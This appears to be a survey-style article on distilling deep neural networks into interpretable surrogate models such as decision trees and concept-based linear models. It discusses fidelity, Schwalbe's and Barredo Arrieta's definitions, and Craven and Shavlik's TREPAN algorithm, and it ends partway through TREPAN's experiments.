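# Distilling deep neural networks into interpretable surrogate models, and why image networks need symbolic inputs

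## What it means to distil a neural network into a readable model

In explainable AI, model distillation means fitting a simple model, such as a short formula or a decision tree, to imitate a deep neural network, so that people can study the simple model instead. The simple model is usually called a surrogate. Researchers are interested in surrogates because a deep network can sort photographs or grade loan applications very well, but it does so using millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons. A doctor or safety engineer who has to answer for the network's decisions needs more than its output.

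Whether a surrogate explains anything depends on its inputs as much as on its form. A loan officer can understand a decision tree that tests an applicant's age and debts, but even a short tree doesn't make sense to people if it tests the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. Much of the work on image networks is therefore about where to get inputs that people can understand.

### The basic terms

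A deep neural network (DNN) is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an output by passing it through many layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the new list on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A classifier outputs a class, such as "gull" or "tern", usually with a probability for every class.

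The input $x$ for an image network is an array of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Such an input is non-symbolic, because any one of these numbers means almost nothing on its own. Age, colour and the number of missed payments are symbolic inputs, because a person can understand each one by itself.

A linear model multiplies every input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

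$$g(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

In a linear model, each weight shows how far a change in its input moves the output. A decision tree is a branching series of tests. For example, a tree might first test whether a bird has a forked tail and output "tern" if it does. If it doesn't, the tree tests for a black cap, and outputs "tern" if the bird has one and "gull" if not. Both kinds of model have a simple form, but a linear model with 150,528 weights or a tree with ten thousand branches is too large for a person to understand.

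If a layer outputs 512 numbers, every image corresponds to one point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines a concept as a notion that people can describe in ordinary language and attach as a label to an image or a patch of it, such as "rainy" for a scene, "leg" for a part, or "striped" for a texture. A concept model is a simple model that predicts a concept from a point in latent space, and its prediction for an image is called a concept output. Researchers usually train concept models on labelled example images.

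### Schwalbe's definition and its rivals

In a review, Schwalbe defines model distillation as approximating all or part of what a deep neural network does with a more interpretable model, such as a linear model or a decision tree, citing a 2020 survey of explainable AI by Arrieta and colleagues. Schwalbe adds that an interpretable surrogate needs symbolic inputs, such as colour or age, and that concept models attached to the finished network can supply these when the network's own inputs are non-symbolic, as images are.

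"More interpretable" is a relative term, so it covers many kinds of model. Schwalbe's list of surrogates ranges from sets of logical rules to a graph neural network, which operates on nodes and the links between them. Few people would call a graph neural network readable, even if its nodes represent recognisable parts of an image.

An earlier definition is stricter about the student model and looser about its inputs. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) describe distillation as training an inherently transparent model $g$ to mimic the input and output behaviour of a finished network $f$, so that $g(x) \approx f(x)$. They set no general condition on what the inputs mean, and write that the distilled model still takes the original data as input. They distinguish local approximation, which imitates the network on a small subset of inputs, from model translation, which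 imitates it over an entire dataset. They acknowledge that even a good imitation reveals little about the network's internal representations, and that its explanation is a hypothesis about why the network assigned a label.

Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) call these surrogates "interpretable proxies" in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks. They agree with Schwalbe that linear models, trees and rule sets are interpretable only if their input features are, but this isn't independent support, since Schwalbe wrote that part of the survey. According to the survey, these features may already be in the network's input, may be among its outputs or intermediate outputs, or may have to be extracted from its internal representation. In one of the survey's examples, a network classifies a person as asleep because the eyes are closed. Highlighted pixels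 can mark where the eyes are but can't express that they are closed, as a rule can.

The disagreement over inputs matters for images but not for a table of loan applications, where the original data are already symbolic and Ras and colleagues' formula is sufficient. Image pixels are not symbolic, so a surrogate can satisfy $g(x) \approx f(x)$ perfectly while its reader learns nothing from it. Schwalbe's condition on inputs rules out such surrogates.

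A more recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), writes the task as an optimisation problem. With $f$ for the network and $\mathcal{G}$ for a family of readable models, the aim is

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, f) + \lambda R(g)$$

Here $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the network, $R$ measures how complicated $g$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity to give up for simplicity. In practice, a researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, records its outputs and trains $g$ on them as if they were the true answers. Distillation differs from pruning, which deletes weights or units and leaves a smaller network of the same kind, because the surrogate can belong to a different family of models.

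### Distillation as compression

In most of machine learning, "distillation" means training a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger model or group of models, whether or not the small one is readable. In 2006 Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil showed how to compress an ensemble, a large group of models whose predictions are averaged, into a single small model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the idea and gave it its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to avoid the delay and expense of running a large network or an ensemble for millions of users.

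Their method relies on the probabilities that the large network assigns to the wrong classes. A photograph of a BMW has a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a much larger one than of passing for a carrot, and that ratio carries information about how the large network generalises. To make such small numbers count in training, Hinton and colleagues soften the probabilities. If $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, the softened probability is

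$$s_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher $T$ spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. On images of handwritten digits, a large network with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors after ordinary training, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities at $T = 20$.

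That result is useful for compression, but the smaller network still has more than a million weights and is about as opaque as its teacher. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) describes all such methods, also called "model compression", "mimicking models" and "teacher-student models", as a transfer from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one. These terms fit distillation for both compression and interpretability, since a cumbersome model may be too large or too slow for an engineer, or too hard to follow for someone who has to explain its decisions. Both can use the same training procedure and differ only in the choice of student.

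### Borderline cases

Distilling a network into a readable model means training a student model that people can read on the network's outputs, then measuring how well the two agree. Without that measurement, nobody knows whether the student describes this network or some other function. Several familiar techniques meet only some of these requirements.

A decision tree trained on the true labels of the same dataset is readable, but it is an alternative classifier, not an explanation of the network. It may still agree with the network most of the time, since two classifiers that are each right on 95 percent of images must agree on at least 90 percent, however they work. On an easy task, then, high agreement is weak evidence that a surrogate has captured anything specific to the network.

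A heatmap, which colours the pixels that most influenced one output, is harder to classify. Schwalbe describes heatmaps as essentially a simple linear approximation of the network's behaviour, valid for a single image. But nobody can feed a heatmap a second image and compare the result with the network's output. A linear model fitted around one image does allow that comparison, so it counts as a local surrogate even if its maker displays the weights as a coloured map.

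Whether a concept bottleneck model is a surrogate depends on how it is trained. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict concepts, such as bone spurs, and then compute the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. Training such a model from scratch on true labels produces an interpretable network, but there is no teacher for it to be faithful to. Schwalbe reports that Haselhoff and colleagues (2021) instead fitted a concept bottleneck model to an existing classifier, using only the classifier's inputs and outputs, which is distillation by any of the definitions. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study an intermediate version that keeps the early layers of a trained network frozen, reads concepts from them and trains a new final classifier on the correct answers.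 This model is structured like a surrogate, but because it isn't trained to match the original network's outputs, it replaces that network's decision rule without describing it.

Finally, a surrogate may imitate only the network's last layers and leave the earlier ones in place. Schwalbe's phrase about approximating part of a DNN explicitly covers this case. It also fits $g(x) \approx f(x)$ if $g$ is the whole chain from the image through the original layers to the surrogate's output. Most surrogates over concepts work this way, so only the last part of the chain is readable.

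### Fidelity and accuracy

Agreement with the network goes by the name of fidelity. For a classifier, *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) gives the plain version: the percentage of examples on which the tree and the deep model make the same prediction. Over $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and with $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise,

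$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)], \qquad \text{accuracy}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = y_i]$$

Fidelity is calculated without the true labels. Suppose a network sorts ten photographs into gulls and terns and gets eight right, and a surrogate gives the same output as the network on nine of the ten. The surrogate's fidelity is 0.9, but its accuracy depends on whether the network was right about the tenth photograph. If the network was right, the surrogate is wrong about that photograph and its accuracy is 0.7. If the network was wrong, the surrogate must be right, because there are only two classes, and its accuracy is 0.9. With three or more classes, its accuracy could also be 0.8, because it could replace one wrong answer with another. In general, the surrogate's accuracy differs from the network's by at most $1 - \text{fidelity}$.

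Being more accurate than the network does not make a surrogate a better explanation of it. When the surrogate correctly classifies a photograph that the network gets wrong, it misdescribes the network's behaviour, and a safety engineer using the surrogate to find the network's mistakes would miss that one.

When the output is a number instead of a class, exact agreement is too much to expect, and researchers often use the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces:

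$$R^2(f, g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) applied this measure to a dataset of medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate predicted the network's outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.92. The network scored 0.87 against the real costs, but the surrogate scored only 0.67, which was worse than the 0.78 of a linear model trained directly on the data. So a surrogate can imitate a network closely and still lose much of its predictive accuracy. The loss may be this large partly because of this particular network. If it had correctly learned the average cost for each kind of patient, the best linear fit to its outputs would be nearly the same as the best linear fit to the data.

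The more faithful a surrogate is to the network, the harder it usually is to read. Houben and colleagues list accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency between training sessions as the criteria for a surrogate, and note that they usually conflict. Consistency gets the least attention. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that the structure of many trees distilled from a model may depend more on the particular data used to fit them than on the model itself, so two analysts could distil the same network, report similar fidelity and get different explanations.

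Perfect fidelity is sometimes possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that turns an ensemble of decision trees into a single tree with the same output for every possible input. For deep networks, researchers normally measure fidelity as agreement on a finite set of examples, and the result holds only for similar inputs.

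### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate is meant to match the network over all its inputs, while a local one has to match it only near a chosen input $x_0$. In one of Eshbaugh's tests, a network learned the curve $y = x \sin x$ between −4 and 4 almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$), but the best straight line through the network's outputs explained none of their variation. A straight line still works well close to any single point. The curve falls by about 2.8 units per unit of $x$ near $x = 3$ and rises at the same rate near $x = -3$, so a line fitted at either point is a good local surrogate there but would be badly wrong at the other.

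A local surrogate can therefore stay simple where a global one cannot, but it may be unclear how far it applies. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the definition of the neighbourhood and the fraction of test cases in which the local fit is acceptable. A global surrogate, by contrast, may smooth away differences in the network's behaviour between regions.

### Surrogates over concepts

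For images, Schwalbe's two claims lead to a surrogate in two stages:

$$g(x) = q(p(x))$$

The function $p$ maps the image to a short list of concept outputs, and $q$ maps that list to the network's output. Suppose $p$ returns 0.9 for "forked tail" and 0.2 for "black cap", and $q$ is a linear model that computes $3 \times \text{tail} + 2 \times \text{cap} - 2$ and returns "tern" if the result is positive and "gull" otherwise. The result is 1.1, so the output is "tern". A tail score of 0.1 would have given −1.3 and the output "gull", and a reader can follow this reasoning and dispute it.

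Only $q$ is readable in this way. When the concept models read from a latent space, $p$ includes all the network's layers up to that point, which remain opaque. The concept list also limits fidelity. If two photographs have identical concept outputs but the network puts them in different classes, $q$ must differ from the network on at least one of them, however complicated $q$ becomes. A low fidelity score may mean that the network uses something the list leaves out, such as the water in the background.

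A high score does not prove that the list is right. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the learned concept outputs with meaningless random mixtures of the network's internal values and still got competitive accuracy. They also show how this can happen. If the images' points in latent space all lie in a flat subspace of $m$ dimensions and the network's last step is linear, then $m$ random mixtures are generally enough to reconstruct each point exactly, and a linear $q$ can undo the mixing and return the network's own prediction every time. Such a surrogate would have a fidelity of 1 even if the input labelled "forked tail" were only a random mixture. So besides checking $q(p(x))$ against the network, somebody has to check $p$ against images in which people have marked the tails.

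## What the survey by Arrieta and colleagues says

Schwalbe's definition of model distillation cites *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey mostly about other topics. In it, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) sorted about 400 works on making machine learning models understandable. The journal version appeared in *Information Fusion* in 2020. They never define "model distillation", but they describe surrogates as "explanation by simplification" and give criteria for whether a model is readable. Those criteria support Schwalbe's demand for symbolic inputs, although Schwalbe doesn't cite them for it.

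### A definition that depends on the audience

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start from a definition that Gunning wrote in 2017 for DARPA, the US defence research agency. He defined explainable AI as a set of techniques that let people understand, trust and manage AI systems. They object that this leaves out other reasons for wanting an explanation, such as checking fairness or looking for causes. They then take a dictionary definition of "explanation" and note that the audience determines both which details count as reasons and whether those details make anything clear. They therefore call an AI system explainable to a given audience if it gives reasons or details that help that audience understand how it works.

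A model as simple as logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, is transparent to a statistician, but a lay reader may need charts to follow it. Arrieta and colleagues cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10 percent of cases when they saw results as probabilities, and in 46 percent when they saw natural frequencies (such as "3 out of 100 people"). The inputs of a surrogate also have to suit the reader. "Black cap" is a good input for a birdwatcher, but not for somebody who doesn't know which part of a bird is its cap.

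However, the definition requires clear reasons but does not require that they be true. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also review an older definition from Guidotti and colleagues (2018), who describe an explanation as both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to people. That is close to a description of a surrogate, and it requires fidelity, which the newer definition does not. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues presumably want fidelity too, since they later ask that explanations represent the model being explained.

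### Two taxonomies

The first taxonomy separates transparent models, which people can understand as they are, from post-hoc methods, which explain a trained model that people can't understand. The transparent models are linear and logistic regression, decision trees, rule learners, Bayesian models, generalised additive models (which add up one smooth curve per input) and k-nearest neighbours (which gives a new case the majority class of the most similar known cases). The post-hoc methods are text explanations, visualisations, local explanations, example cases, simplification, and feature relevance, which scores how much each input matters.

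A surrogate belongs to both groups because it is a transparent model built as a post-hoc explanation of another model. It therefore has to imitate the network well and be readable.

The second taxonomy covers only deep learning and extends a scheme by Gilpin and colleagues (2018). One branch covers how a network processes an input, and includes linear surrogates, decision trees and extracted rules. Another covers what the network's layers, units and internal vectors represent. A surrogate that takes concepts as inputs needs both kinds of research, because it gets those inputs from what the network represents and uses them to describe how the network decides. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss network dissection, which treats single units of an image network as concept detectors, but they present it as a way to measure interpretability, not as a source of inputs for surrogates.

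### Explanation by simplification

Explanation by simplification rebuilds "a whole new system" from the trained model. The new model should resemble the old one as closely as possible, be less complex and keep a similar performance score. The first two aims correspond to the two terms of the optimisation formula in the previous section. The third, accuracy on the task, follows from the first only when fidelity is very high.

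Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat simplification as a broad category. They write that almost all the simplification methods that work on any model rely on rule extraction, but they also include LIME, which fits a linear model around a single input. One method for tree ensembles illustrates the basic approach. It draws random samples of data, labels them with the ensemble, and trains a single simpler model on those labels. Other methods use the original model's internal structure. DeepRED, for example, splits a network with several hidden layers into its neurons and describes them with decision trees and rules.

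Arrieta and colleagues also mention that the simplified model is usually easier to implement. They treat this as a by-product, though it is the main purpose of model compression.

### Where the word "distillation" appears

"Distillation" is not a category in the survey, and the term appears only in descriptions of particular methods. One of these methods audits black-box risk scores by distilling the scoring model and making comparisons with the distilled model. It includes a statistical test for whether the auditor's data lack a key feature that the scoring model was trained on. This test is useful because a surrogate that lacks an important feature may attribute its effect to another feature that tends to occur with it. The same error can occur when a surrogate's list of visual concepts is incomplete.

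Another is Interpretable Mimic Learning, which Che and colleagues (2016) used to predict outcomes in intensive care. It approximates a trained network with gradient boosting trees, a sum of many small trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call the result an interpretable model, but elsewhere they write that combined trees lose every transparent property. They also list tree ensembles, which include this surrogate, among the models that need post-hoc explanation.

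Arrieta and colleagues also use "distillation" to mean compressing an ensemble into a single model, citing Hinton and colleagues. They classify that work as explanation by simplification, even though its student network is about as opaque as its teacher.

The survey supports the substance of Schwalbe's definition but not all of its wording. It clearly describes fitting a simpler model to resemble a trained one, and it counts linear models and decision trees as transparent. Schwalbe cites the survey directly after those two examples, perhaps only to support them. Schwalbe's definition also covers approximating *part* of a network, whereas explanation by simplification involves a whole new system. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do allow for simplified models that represent only certain sections of the original, but their example is LIME, which covers a small region of possible inputs, not a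 subset of the layers. This part of Schwalbe's definition is important for images because most surrogates over concepts replace only a network's later layers, but the survey doesn't supply it.

### Three levels of transparency

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish three levels of transparency, using terms from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018). A model is simulatable if a person can think through the whole of it. It is decomposable if a person can understand every input, parameter and calculation without additional tools. It is algorithmically transparent if a person can use mathematical analysis to understand how it turns inputs into outputs. Every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

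A linear model or a decision tree can be at any of the three levels, depending on its size and its inputs:

| Level | Linear model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Readable inputs with very few interactions | Small tree that tests a few features with clear meanings |
| Decomposable | Readable inputs, but too many to consider at once | Too large to work through as a whole, but each test is still readable |
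| Only algorithmically transparent | Inputs and interactions too complex to analyse without mathematical tools | Very large tree with complex relations between features |

A linear model that scores loan applicants on age, debts and missed payments is simulatable, because a loan officer can work out a score by hand. With 200 more inputs of the same kind, nobody can keep the whole model in mind, but each weight still makes sense, so the model is decomposable. If the three original inputs are instead replaced with three different weighted mixtures of them, and the originals can be recovered from the mixtures, a linear model with adjusted weights can give every applicant exactly the same score. This model is as short as the original, but its inputs no longer mean anything to the loan officer, so it drops straight to the lowest level.

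Size and obscure inputs are therefore separate problems. The survey states that decomposability requires every input to be readily interpretable, and that a linear model over highly engineered features is "far from being *decomposable*". It makes similar points about decision trees, k-nearest neighbours and Bayesian models.

The survey applies this requirement to engineered features, not pixels, but pixels fail it too. Making a surrogate smaller makes it easier to calculate by hand but does not make its pixel inputs easier to understand. For example, a linear model over a five-by-five greyscale image has only 25 weights, so a person could work through the calculation by hand, but they still would not know what it means for the ninth pixel to count against "tern".

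The decomposability requirement is harder to apply to a surrogate over concepts. In the two-stage model $q(p(x))$, only $q$ can be decomposable, and only if its inputs mean what their names suggest. If the "forked tail" input also carries information about the background, a person who takes the name literally will misunderstand the input's weight.

The idea that a learned model should consist of meaningful pieces long predates deep learning on images. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote a postulate that Michalski published in 1983, when machine learning researchers worked largely with symbols. He wanted computers to produce symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same observations. Each component should be understandable as a single "chunk" of information and directly interpretable in natural language, and the description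 should combine quantitative and qualitative concepts.

"Forked tail" meets this standard, unlike the brightness of a pixel. But Michalski was writing about programs that learn from data, not surrogates that imitate another model. For surrogates, the postulate is a good guide to readability but not to fidelity. A network may classify terns in a way that no ornithologist would describe, and a surrogate that sounds like an expert would then misrepresent it.

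### Image networks in the survey

One of the survey's tables lists the usual post-hoc methods for each kind of opaque model:

| Model | Usual post-hoc methods |
|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | Simplification or feature relevance |
| Support vector machine | Simplification or local explanations |
| Multi-layer neural network | Simplification, feature relevance or visualisation |
| Convolutional neural network | Feature relevance or visualisation |
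| Recurrent neural network | Feature relevance |

A support vector machine separates classes with a boundary in a space of many dimensions. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, and a recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, step by step. The survey lists simplification for ordinary multi-layer networks but not for convolutional ones, which were the standard choice for images at the time. Its more detailed chart of the literature includes about twenty works on simplifying multi-layer networks but only one each for convolutional and recurrent networks.

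One would expect this if surrogates over pixels explain little. Researchers who wanted to explain an image classifier usually made heatmaps or pictures of what its units respond to, and a person can look at these without a name for every pixel.

But the table is weak evidence for that explanation. It shows what researchers usually did, not what they tried without success. It also sorts networks by architecture instead of by input, and multi-layer networks can take images too, as the digit classifiers of Hinton and colleagues do. The entry for recurrent networks fits the explanation especially poorly, because simplification is missing there too, even though these networks often process words, which are symbolic inputs.

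Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give two other reasons, neither of which involves symbolic inputs. First, they write that simplification gets harder as the number of layers grows, and that feature relevance has become more popular as a result. Most of the simplification techniques they found were for networks with a single hidden layer. Second, they consider convolutional networks easier to explain than other types because people are good at understanding visual data. Depth, the ease of understanding visual data, and unreadable inputs may all have contributed, but we can't tell from a count of publications how much each one did.

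Arrieta and colleagues describe two surrogates for image networks, so their table doesn't show that such surrogates are impossible. One is a decision tree by Zhang and colleagues (2019), the only simplification method they list for convolutional networks. The other is a linear model that LIME fits to patches of an image. Neither uses single pixels as inputs.

### The approximation dilemma and the call for metrics

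An explanation has to be simple enough for its audience but must not leave out anything essential about the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call this tension the approximation dilemma. Suppose a tree with six leaves matches a network on 85 percent of inputs, and one with 200 leaves matches it on 97 percent. The small tree may suit a patient who wants to know roughly what matters, while an engineer looking for rare failures needs the large one. The audience therefore helps to set $\lambda$, the weight on simplicity in the earlier formula.

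The survey gives no rule for this choice. A fidelity score alone doesn't settle it either, because the 15 percent of inputs that the small tree gets wrong may be harmless borderline cases or may include every case of a rare disease.

Arrieta and colleagues want the field to agree on general, quantitative metrics, but leave their design to the wider community. They think these metrics should cover the quality and usefulness of explanations, people's satisfaction with them, and their effects on people's understanding and trust and on the model's performance. The techniques they list include computational measures of an explainer's fidelity. They add that simplification is easier to quantify than visualisation, because one can count the parameters or components it removes. That is true, but the 25-pixel model above would score very well on such a count.

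In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) reviewed application papers that add a post-hoc explanation to a model and then call the model explainable. In 81 percent of them, the researchers had not evaluated the explanation method, so "explainable" often meant only that somebody had run an explanation tool. This result is about people who use explanation methods rather than those who invent them, and it covers far more than surrogates.

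### The case for combining networks and symbols

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues recommend combining neural networks with symbolic methods, such as rules and knowledge bases. They draw on Miller's (2019) review of how people explain things to each other. Miller found that good explanations are contrastive, meaning they show why the answer was X instead of Y. Good explanations are also selective and rely more on causes than on probabilities. Established rules make it easy to express contrasts, such as that a bird is a tern and not a gull because its tail is forked. A knowledge base, which stores facts and relations in symbolic form, can process information in qualitative terms from the start. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues conclude that neural-symbolic methods could give convincing explanations while keeping or improving performance.

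This is a reasonable case for explaining with rules, but it assumes the symbols are already available. For a photograph, something first has to decide whether the tail is forked, and that is usually another neural network. If that network makes a mistake, the rule-based explanation will be wrong but still clear and convincing.

Some of the hybrids in the survey don't need named concepts. One pairs a network with a "twin", a nearest-neighbour model that uses the network's feature weights to find similar known cases. The explanation is a set of examples, and the user has to work out what they have in common. Elsewhere, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues endorse the view that a truly explainable model should not leave this work to its users.

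### What later surveys kept and changed

Three of the original authors, Del Ser, Díaz-Rodríguez and Herrera, helped write a larger successor with the same main title, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. In it, Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023) examined 410 articles from January 2016 to October 2022. They kept the emphasis on the audience and recommended tailoring explanations to types of user, but replaced the two-part division with four parts: explaining the data, explaining the model, post-hoc explanation, and assessing the explanations. The fourth part is the most useful addition for surrogates because it treats checking an explanation as a separate task.

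Ali and colleagues also add a middle category of "grey-box" models, which people can partly interpret if the designer is careful. Their examples are Bayesian networks and fuzzy rule systems, both of which the earlier survey had classed as transparent. This is a sensible correction to that survey, although its three levels of transparency already allowed for differences among transparent models.

They are blunter than their predecessors about how little an explanation can guarantee. They say that a well-known heatmap method can't ensure that a network is fit for medical diagnosis, and that explanation tools are necessary but not sufficient for deciding whether to trust a system. The earlier survey had already argued that responsible AI also needs fairness, privacy and accountability. Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*,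 likewise treat transparency as only one of seven requirements.

Later authors haven't settled on either division. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) uses the four parts, and warns that a post-hoc explanation of one outcome may not reflect the model's overall behavior. That criticism applies more to local surrogates than to global ones. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) returns to the division between interpretable models and post-hoc methods, citing Barredo Arrieta and colleagues both for this and for the claim that black-box models often outperform interpretable ones. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues qualify that claim. They expect complex models to be more accurate when the function to be learned is complex and the data are varied and plentiful, but not necessarily when the data are well structured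 and the features are good. They also endorse guidelines that recommend considering a standard interpretable model first. Using one would make a surrogate unnecessary.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hoped for a common vocabulary, but a few years later Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) reviewed the field's many surveys in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* and still found a wide variety of terms and evaluation criteria. According to *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025), post-hoc explanations can change greatly when the input changes slightly, and adversaries can manipulate them. They are also hard to make faithful, because someone who explains a finished model has no control over it. Surrogates are post-hoc explanations, so they can have these problems even when they are readable.

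The survey's account of the state of the art is out of date. It describes convolutional networks as the best models for every basic vision task, but researchers have since built many leading image models from transformers, a different architecture. Its coverage of surrogates became outdated even sooner. Its table lists almost no simplification methods for image networks, which was a fair record of 2019, but researchers began to fill that gap almost immediately. Schwalbe lists nine methods that distil image networks by way of concepts, and six of them date from 2020 or 2021, after Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had finished their search.

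## TREPAN: a decision tree over inputs that already have names

The TREPAN algorithm builds a decision tree that imitates a trained neural network. Craven and Shavlik presented it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* in 1995, when networks were small and often took their inputs from the columns of a table. TREPAN uses the network as a black box, so it works on any classifier that returns a class for an input.

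### The network as an oracle

An ordinary decision-tree algorithm, such as Quinlan's C4.5, learns from a fixed set of examples with correct answers, and each test in the tree divides those examples further. If 303 patients split evenly at each of four tests in a row, only about 19 reach the end of each branch, too few to choose a fifth test reliably.

Craven and Shavlik get around this shortage because they want to describe the network, which can label any input. Learning theorists call such a source of labels an oracle. TREPAN first replaces the correct labels in the training data with the network's outputs. Then, wherever too few examples reach a node of the tree, it generates more inputs and labels them with the network. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each test.

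The generated inputs must reach that node. If the path to it requires an age over 50 and no chest pain, every generated patient must meet both conditions. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, keeping only values the path allows.

Drawing features separately can produce odd cases, such as a loan applicant aged 19 with thirty years of employment. Craven (1996) calls this a significant limitation in his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, and partly corrects it. The thesis version re-estimates the distributions from the training examples that reach a node, if the new distributions differ significantly from those higher up the tree. Below a test for "age under 25", lengths of employment would then come only from young applicants. Craven still found that these simple distributions missed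 several known dependencies between features in data about telephone faults.

TREPAN would fail on photographs because it would choose each pixel's brightness without regard to its neighbours, producing images that look like television static. Estimating the distributions again lower in the tree would hardly help, because a few tests on pixels leave thousands of others unconstrained. The network would still assign the static a class, but we would learn little from that class about how the network handles photographs.

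### Tests that count conditions

C4.5 tests one feature at a time. TREPAN can also use an m-of-n test, which lists $n$ conditions and passes an input if at least $m$ of them hold. For example, 2-of-{forked tail, black cap, slender bill} passes any bird with two or more of those traits. A tree that tests one trait at a time needs five nodes to express the same rule.

To build such a test, TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's classes. It then tries adding another condition, either keeping $m$ the same, which makes the test easier to pass, or raising $m$ by one, which makes it harder. It keeps the addition if the new test separates the classes better. In the thesis version, the addition must also change how the test divides the inputs by a statistically significant amount, because a long search would otherwise add conditions that help only by chance.

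An m-of-n test makes it harder to generate inputs, because an input can pass it in several ways. Craven gives an example with a number $x_1$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a feature $x_2$ that is true half the time. The path requires $x_1 > 0.4$ and at least one of two other conditions, $x_1 < 0.6$ and $x_2$ = true. Once $x_1$ is above 0.4, these have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN chooses one of them to enforce, with probabilities in the same ratio (2/5 and 3/5), and draws the remaining values at random.

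This procedure gives the features a slightly inaccurate joint distribution under the constraints, although Craven writes that the distribution is correct. In the example, both conditions should hold in 25 percent of the inputs that TREPAN generates, but they hold in 40 percent. The labels are still right, because the network classifies every input, but the tree gives some kinds of input a little too much weight.

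TREPAN also never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path. Without that rule, finding an input that passes all the tests could become a very hard logic problem.

### Choosing which node to expand

C4.5 can expand its branches in any order, because it finishes them all. TREPAN usually stops early to keep the tree small, so the order matters. It gives each unexpanded node $n$ the score

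$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where $\text{reach}(n)$ is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and $\text{fidelity}(n)$ is the share of those on which the tree currently agrees with the network. The score is therefore the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that node.

Suppose 40 percent of inputs reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network 90 percent of the time. Its score is $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$. Another node receives 10 percent of inputs, but the tree agrees with the network on half of them, so its score is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. TREPAN expands the second node, even though fewer inputs reach it. The score is an upper limit on the improvement, and the actual gain may be much smaller if no simple test separates the classes at that node.

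A node becomes a leaf when TREPAN is confident that nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik require a probability below 0.05 that the most common class covers less than 95 percent of them. By the formula in Craven's thesis, 52 inputs are enough if the network puts every one of them in the same class:

$$\frac{z^2(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon} = \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.95}{0.05} \approx 51.4$$

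The user also sets a maximum number of internal nodes (nodes that contain a test). This limit serves the same purpose as $\lambda$ in the general formula for surrogates but is easier to choose, because a doctor can say how large a tree she is willing to read. The thesis version can also compare the successive trees on separate data and return the one with the highest fidelity.

### The experiment on four datasets

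Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems with two classes each:

- Heart disease: 303 patients, with 13 features such as sex and type of chest pain.
- Promoters: 468 DNA sequences, with 57 features that each give the base at one position. The task is to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts.
- Protein coding: 20,000 DNA sequences, with 64 features that each record whether a particular three-letter DNA "word" is present. The task is to recognise sequences that encode proteins.
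- Voting: 435 members of the US House of Representatives, with 15 features that record their votes. The task is to predict their party. Craven and Shavlik removed the vote on physician fees to make this harder.

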